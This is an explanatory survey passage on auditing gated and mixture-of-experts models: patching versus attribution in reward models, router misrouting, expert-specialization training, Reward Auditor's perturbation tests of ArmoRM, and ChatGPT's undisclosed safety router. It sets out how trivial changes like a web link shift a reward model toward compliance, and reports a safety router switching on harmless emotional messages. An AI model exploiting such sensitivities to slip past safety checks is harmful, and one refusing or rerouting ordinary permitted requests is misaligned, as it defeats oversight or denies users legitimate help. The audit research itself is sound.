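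If attribution predicted the effect of patching, the two rankings of components would have a high positive correlation. The table gives the rank correlations:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Nadaf attributes the disagreement between attribution and patching to redundancy, since other components can compensate for a late one. Part of the disagreement also follows from how the two methods are defined. Suppose component A adds 1 point to the score and also causes a later component B to add 4. Attribution credits A with 1 point and B with 4, but removing A lowers the score by all 5. Early components affect everything after them, so patching will often rank them higher than attribution does. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last feed-forward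 step highest, while patching ranked the first one highest.

The patches may also have disrupted the model. The two responses usually have different words at the same positions, so patching an early component gives each word the activity from a different word. On the same pair, patching the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.3 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. A change that large suggests the patch did more than remove the model's preference.

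Each correlation also comes from a single preference pair, so the table can't show how much the result varies between pairs. Patching all the components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one processor, so testing 20 pairs for each of the three qualities would take about 30 hours per model.

The toolkit replaces ArmoRM's gate with a plain average of the objectives, so these results don't show whether the gate's weights predict verdicts. Testing the gate would be much easier. A researcher could keep the 19 scores for each response, swap in the weights that the gate computes for another prompt, and see whether the preferred response changes. No later layer could compensate for the swap, because the weighted sum is the last step.

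### Whether another route would have been better

A router's choice can be easy to describe without being a good choice. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the experts a router selects with other sets of the same size. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve difficult mathematics problems and kept the correct solutions. At each token in these solutions, they sampled 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-ranked in the final layer. They ran the model with each set and recorded the probability it gave to the token that came next in the solution.

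They then sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternatives:

| | Confident (over 90%) | Ambiguous (50% to 90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice ranks first of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's choice ranks in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability with router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
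| Probability with best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

If the router's choice were no better than the alternatives, it would rank first about 3% of the time and in the top ten about 30%. It does far better than that on confident tokens, where the choice barely changes the probability, but its rank is close to chance on fragile tokens, where the choice matters most. Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, although the router's choice in OLMoE ranked first on 6.4% of fragile tokens.

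The way standard training works offers an explanation. For one token, the derivative of the loss L with respect to expert j's router logit is

∂L/∂rⱼ = gⱼ ∇L · (fⱼ(h) − y) if the layer selects expert j, and 0 otherwise

Here gⱼ is the expert's weight, fⱼ(h) is its output, y is the layer's combined output, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training raises a selected expert's logit if moving the layer's output toward that expert's output would lower the loss. It never compares the selected experts with experts that didn't run. Load balancing can bring neglected experts into use, but it depends on overall usage, not on which expert would have helped with a particular token.

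The 20-point gap on fragile tokens probably overstates what a better router could achieve. The best of 33 sets will beat a typical one even if nothing in the hidden state indicates which set is best. The alternatives are also random variations on the router's own ranking, so the router's choice may tend to rank near the middle. Yoon and colleagues add that the next token in a correct solution may itself have been chosen by luck.

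To test whether a router could achieve some of the missed improvement, they retrained only the final layer's router, using pairs of better and worse routes. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems for most numbers of attempts. On the original solutions, however, the route chosen by the new router ranked first on only 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. A router can therefore achieve some of the missed improvement, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

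### Why interventions work better on some experts

Interventions have had clearer effects on experts whose design or training encouraged distinct roles. In Wang and colleagues' sparse reward models, raising the weight of an expert chosen for an attribute corrected more verdicts than raising a random expert's weight. The knockouts in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* also sharply changed next-word probabilities.

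Training seems to be an important reason for the difference. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two language models with the same architecture and data but different training objectives. In the standard model, each token could go to any expert. In EMO, the router chose a limited pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use that pool. Since a document usually covers one subject, this encouraged groups of experts to specialize in subjects.

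The researchers then kept only the quarter of experts that the router used most for a given subject. EMO's accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 point, while the standard model's fell by about 10. When they kept experts at random instead, accuracy dropped quickly toward the level of guessing as they kept fewer. The full EMO model was about as accurate as the standard one on most tests, though it scored 12.0 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 13.9 for the standard model.

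This is good evidence that training affects how much a model depends on experts outside a subject's group. But keeping a group is a different test from removing it. To meet a selectivity rule like the one for Command A+, removing the mathematics experts from the full model would have to harm performance in mathematics but not in other subjects. The EMO researchers suggest switching off groups linked to unwanted content, but they haven't tested this.

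The experts' position in the model also matters. A reward model adds up its experts' scores, and no later layer can restore what a researcher changes. Removing a single expert still may not change which response scores higher, because the other experts' scores can outweigh the missing one. Raising an expert's weight to 1 is an easier test to pass, because it removes every other expert's score from the total.

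Bandarkar and colleagues showed that ordinary language models also have experts that matter. They chose experts separately for each question, comparing cases where the model succeeded with cases where it failed, instead of ranking experts by overall use. Their method favors facts that the model recalls unreliably. When a model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages, removing the experts had much less effect, perhaps because the model could recall those facts in several ways. Raising the logits of the chosen experts did not improve the answers, so these experts may be necessary but not sufficient for recalling a fact.

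Some behaviors are easier to change because they reinforce themselves. Athmaram and colleagues forced colons in Python code, and the tokens that followed, onto the experts that usually process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for random experts. Forcing only the first four tokens raised it to 60%, because each digit made further digits more likely. Refusals might work similarly, since their opening words strongly influence what follows. Forcing a few tokens onto experts associated with refusals, with matched random experts as a control, would test this.

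## Auditing gated systems from the outside

Masking an expert or swapping a gate's weights requires access to the model's internals. Users, regulators and most researchers see only a deployed system's output, which is a chatbot's text or at best a reward model's score. They can still learn a good deal by changing the input in a controlled way and comparing the outputs.

### Paired prompts and repeated runs

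The simplest outside test uses a pair of matched prompts. To find out whether a chatbot becomes more cautious when a user sounds unhappy, an auditor could ask it twice how much ibuprofen to take for a headache, mentioning "a sad week" in one prompt and "a busy week" in the other.

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so running each version of a prompt once shows little. If a chatbot refuses both versions 30% of the time, a single run of each will give different outcomes 42% of the time. With 100 runs of each, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 percentage points between the two refusal rates.

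Even a large difference on one pair could come from a quirk of its wording. Finding a systematic shift takes many pairs, with different medicines and phrasings, and each pair's difference should count as one observation. With 2,000 messages, testing 200 pairs with five runs per version reveals more about general behavior than testing ten pairs with 100 runs per version.

The account's history can also skew the comparison. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones. According to an OpenAI help page, recent activity can also trigger temporary extra checks on a whole account when it uses GPT-5.6. An auditor who sent all the alarming prompts first could therefore change how ChatGPT treats the harmless ones. Sending the two versions from separate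 accounts at about the same time would reduce this risk.

### Reward Auditor's statistical test

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, applies paired testing to reward models. It starts from prompts with a known better and worse response, and makes changes that shouldn't affect which response ranks higher. Five changes alter the prompt by adding quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five alter the responses by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or both translating and formatting them.

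For each example i, the method computes the model's confidence in the better response before the change (Mᵢ) and after it (Mᵢ′), using the Bradley-Terry formula. It then takes the difference and summarizes it over all N examples:

Dᵢ = Mᵢ − Mᵢ′, where M = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

e = mean(D) / sd(D), t = e√N

The effect size e is positive when confidence falls. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the differences many times, recalculating t each time. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the flipped versions show what chance can produce. If c of B random versions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). For example, if four of 999 versions do, the p-value is 0.005. The researchers chose this test because the differences often don't follow a bell curve,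 which an ordinary t-test assumes.

Ten independent tests at a 5% threshold have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the L p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/L. Suppose the four smallest of ten are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.2. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the three smallest p-values pass.

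Zang and colleagues use a version that divides each threshold by an estimated probability that the change has no effect. If that probability is 0.5 for changes to responses, and the fourth p-value comes from one of those changes, its threshold becomes 0.040 and it passes too.

### What the test found in ArmoRM

The researchers audited 26 reward models. The table gives ArmoRM's effect sizes on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark, and † marks a significant fall in confidence (p < 0.01). The safety examples are split into prompts a model should answer and prompts it should refuse.

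| Change | Chat | Should answer | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | −0.07 | 0.70† | −0.45 |
| Punctuation spacing | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.30† |
| Username | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.75† |
| Web link | −0.17 | −0.82 | 0.47† |
| Typing errors | −0.06 | 0.52† | 0.60† |
| Longer responses | −0.22 | 0.36† | −1.72 |
| Markdown | −0.12 | −0.30 | −1.89 |
| Synonyms | 0.35† | 0.41† | 0.16† |
| Translation | 0.50† | 1.18† | 0.74† |
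| Translation and Markdown | 0.00 | 1.19† | −0.04 |

On chat examples, ArmoRM loses confidence only when words are replaced with synonyms or the text is translated. Its confidence can fall without many verdicts changing, and its accuracy on the translated chat examples moved by less than one point. On safety prompts, it is also sensitive to irrelevant details. None of the changes had a significant effect on code or mathematics in RM-Bench.

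Together, the two safety columns show that adding a web link shifts ArmoRM toward compliance. The link raises its confidence in the correct response to prompts that should be answered and lowers it for prompts that should be refused. A username has the same effect, and quotation marks favor refusals. The method tests only for falls in confidence, so it flags the fall in one column and treats the rise in the other as harmless.

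Zang and colleagues also audited FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the single-score model that supplied ArmoRM's frozen backbone. In that model, a web link favors refusals, with effect sizes of 0.58 on prompts the model should answer and −0.73 on those it should refuse. Since the two models share a backbone, the reversal in ArmoRM presumably comes from the 19 scoring heads and gate that ArmoRM adds.

Some of the published figures need checking. Eight of ArmoRM's ten effect sizes for mathematics are identical on two benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The rewrites can also change more than style. In the paper's example of a longer response, the original correctly concludes that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the rewrite concludes that it is a Wednesday, so a reward model should score the rewrite lower.

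Some evidence suggests that the effect sizes matter in practice. The researchers trained chat models on clean and on altered data, using ten of the reward models, five with low risk on this test and five with high risk. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its chat model did after training on altered data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward models' accuracy was a much weaker predictor, at −0.26. Choosing models from the two extremes probably strengthened the first correlation.

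### A gate failure or a scoring failure

For a gated model, the test shows that the final score changed but not which part caused it. In the earlier example of the locked car, the refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and the compliant answer scores 0.8 and 0.1. With a safety weight of 0.50, the refusal leads by 0.10. Suppose adding a web link cuts that lead to 0.03. The gate may have lowered the safety weight to 0.45, or the weight may have stayed the same while the refusal's safety score fell to 0.76. Both changes produce the same lead, but a developer would have to retrain the gate to fix the first and the safety head to fix the second.

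ArmoRM's gate reads only the prompt, so both of its failures on chat, which involve changes to the responses, must come from the heads. Failures that involve changes to the prompt could come from either the heads or the gate, because both depend on the prompt. ArmoRM is public, so a researcher could find out which is responsible by scoring the altered prompt with the gate's weights for the original prompt. If the shift in score disappears, the gate caused it.

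### ChatGPT's model router

Consumer chatbots return no scores, so outsiders depend more on what the company discloses. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The company planned to eventually merge the models into one.

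OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as a fix for a long list of models that he called a "very confusing mess" (Fortune, 2025). But at launch, OpenAI withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Users objected, and Altman soon promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, in a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

Some users also found the router itself opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that OpenAI was using it to save money, according to the news site The Decoder. Within weeks, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

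### Routing sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a second use for the router. According to *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

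Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models during conversations. The user-written *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that data sent by the app revealed an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it was triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025), a much broader category than acute distress. He added that the router worked one message at a time, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

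TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that many paying users were angry that ChatGPT had replaced the model they selected. On OpenAI's forum, users asked for notice and a way to opt out. One wrote in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that a question about an imaginary company's internal politics had triggered the switch. Another complained in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* that the replacement changed the tone of creative and emotional writing. That user had seen the label "GPT-5 used" on the answers, so at least some switches left a visible record.

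OpenAI defends the router by citing the danger of a poor answer to someone in crisis, while users who object say it switches without their consent and catches harmless messages. Both arguments depend on how often the router switches when nobody is in distress, a figure OpenAI doesn't appear to have published. A paired test could estimate it by sending neutral, emotional and crisis-like versions of many messages and counting how often the label changes. If the emotional versions triggered nearly as many switches as the crisis-like ones, the router would be responding to emotion in general.

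In October 2025, OpenAI changed where it routes sensitive messages. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected automatic mode or a model without reasoning. The company said the change was meant to help people more quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. That reduction came from work with mental health experts to improve the model's own responses, so it doesn't measure the benefit of routing.

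### How things stand in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed most automatic switching between fast and reasoning models, ending it for Free and Go users in December 2025. The release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gave the reason as "To maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the decision to cost-cutting, while The Decoder considered slow answers the likely cause.

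For subscribers, automatic switching became optional in March 2026, according to a copy of the release note in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Automatic switching ended on the Plus and Pro plans on September 14, according to the software vendor AI Toolbox. An OpenAI help page from the fall confirms that on these plans the Instant setting no longer moves to a higher thinking level automatically, even if the user asks ChatGPT to "think harder". Users now choose the level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6.2 for every level from Instant to Extra High.

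It is less clear whether ChatGPT still routes sensitive conversations to another model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the center of many complaints, from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026). OpenAI's May 2026 post on sensitive conversations covers safety summaries and changes to training, but it doesn't mention whether the routing continues. Neither do the entries from late September through October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

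### Records that would settle an outside audit

Four kinds of record would let an auditor go beyond paired tests. The first is the version of the gate and of the models behind it. Without this, the auditor can't tell whether a difference between Monday's results and Friday's came from an update.

The second is the gate's weights or selection for each request. In ChatGPT's case, this would include the score that triggered a switch and the threshold it crossed, since the model's name alone doesn't show whether the message was borderline or obvious.

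The third is the options the router didn't choose, with their scores and, for a sample of requests, the responses they would have produced. An auditor could then check whether switching improved the answers, and whether the router does better than a baseline that makes the same choices at random, without using the prompt.

The fourth is access to rerun a request with the gate fixed. Of the four, only this one directly separates a gate failure from a scoring failure.

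| Record | ArmoRM | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate version | Public | None known | None known |
| Weights or selection | All 19 weights | Name of the answering model | Notice and name of the answering model |
| Alternatives not taken | Anyone can compute them | None known | None known |
| Rerun with the gate fixed | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Outsiders can inspect all of ArmoRM because its parameters and code are public, and the same is true of open mixture-of-experts models. Among the consumer products, Claude gives users the clearest notice of a model switch. When safeguards block a request to one of its Fable models, Claude reruns the request on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the response with the model's name, according to an Anthropic help page. The user can switch back, but the same safeguards may block a request again. ChatGPT users can also set the thinking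 level, but OpenAI designed its router for sensitive conversations to override their choice of model.

Companies have reasons to withhold some of these records. Publishing exact scores would help people word harmful requests to stay just under a threshold, and detailed routing logs can reveal what users wrote. Giving the records to a vetted auditor under confidentiality would avoid much of this risk. A regulator could also use a method like RouteScan, which needs neither the prompts nor the responses.
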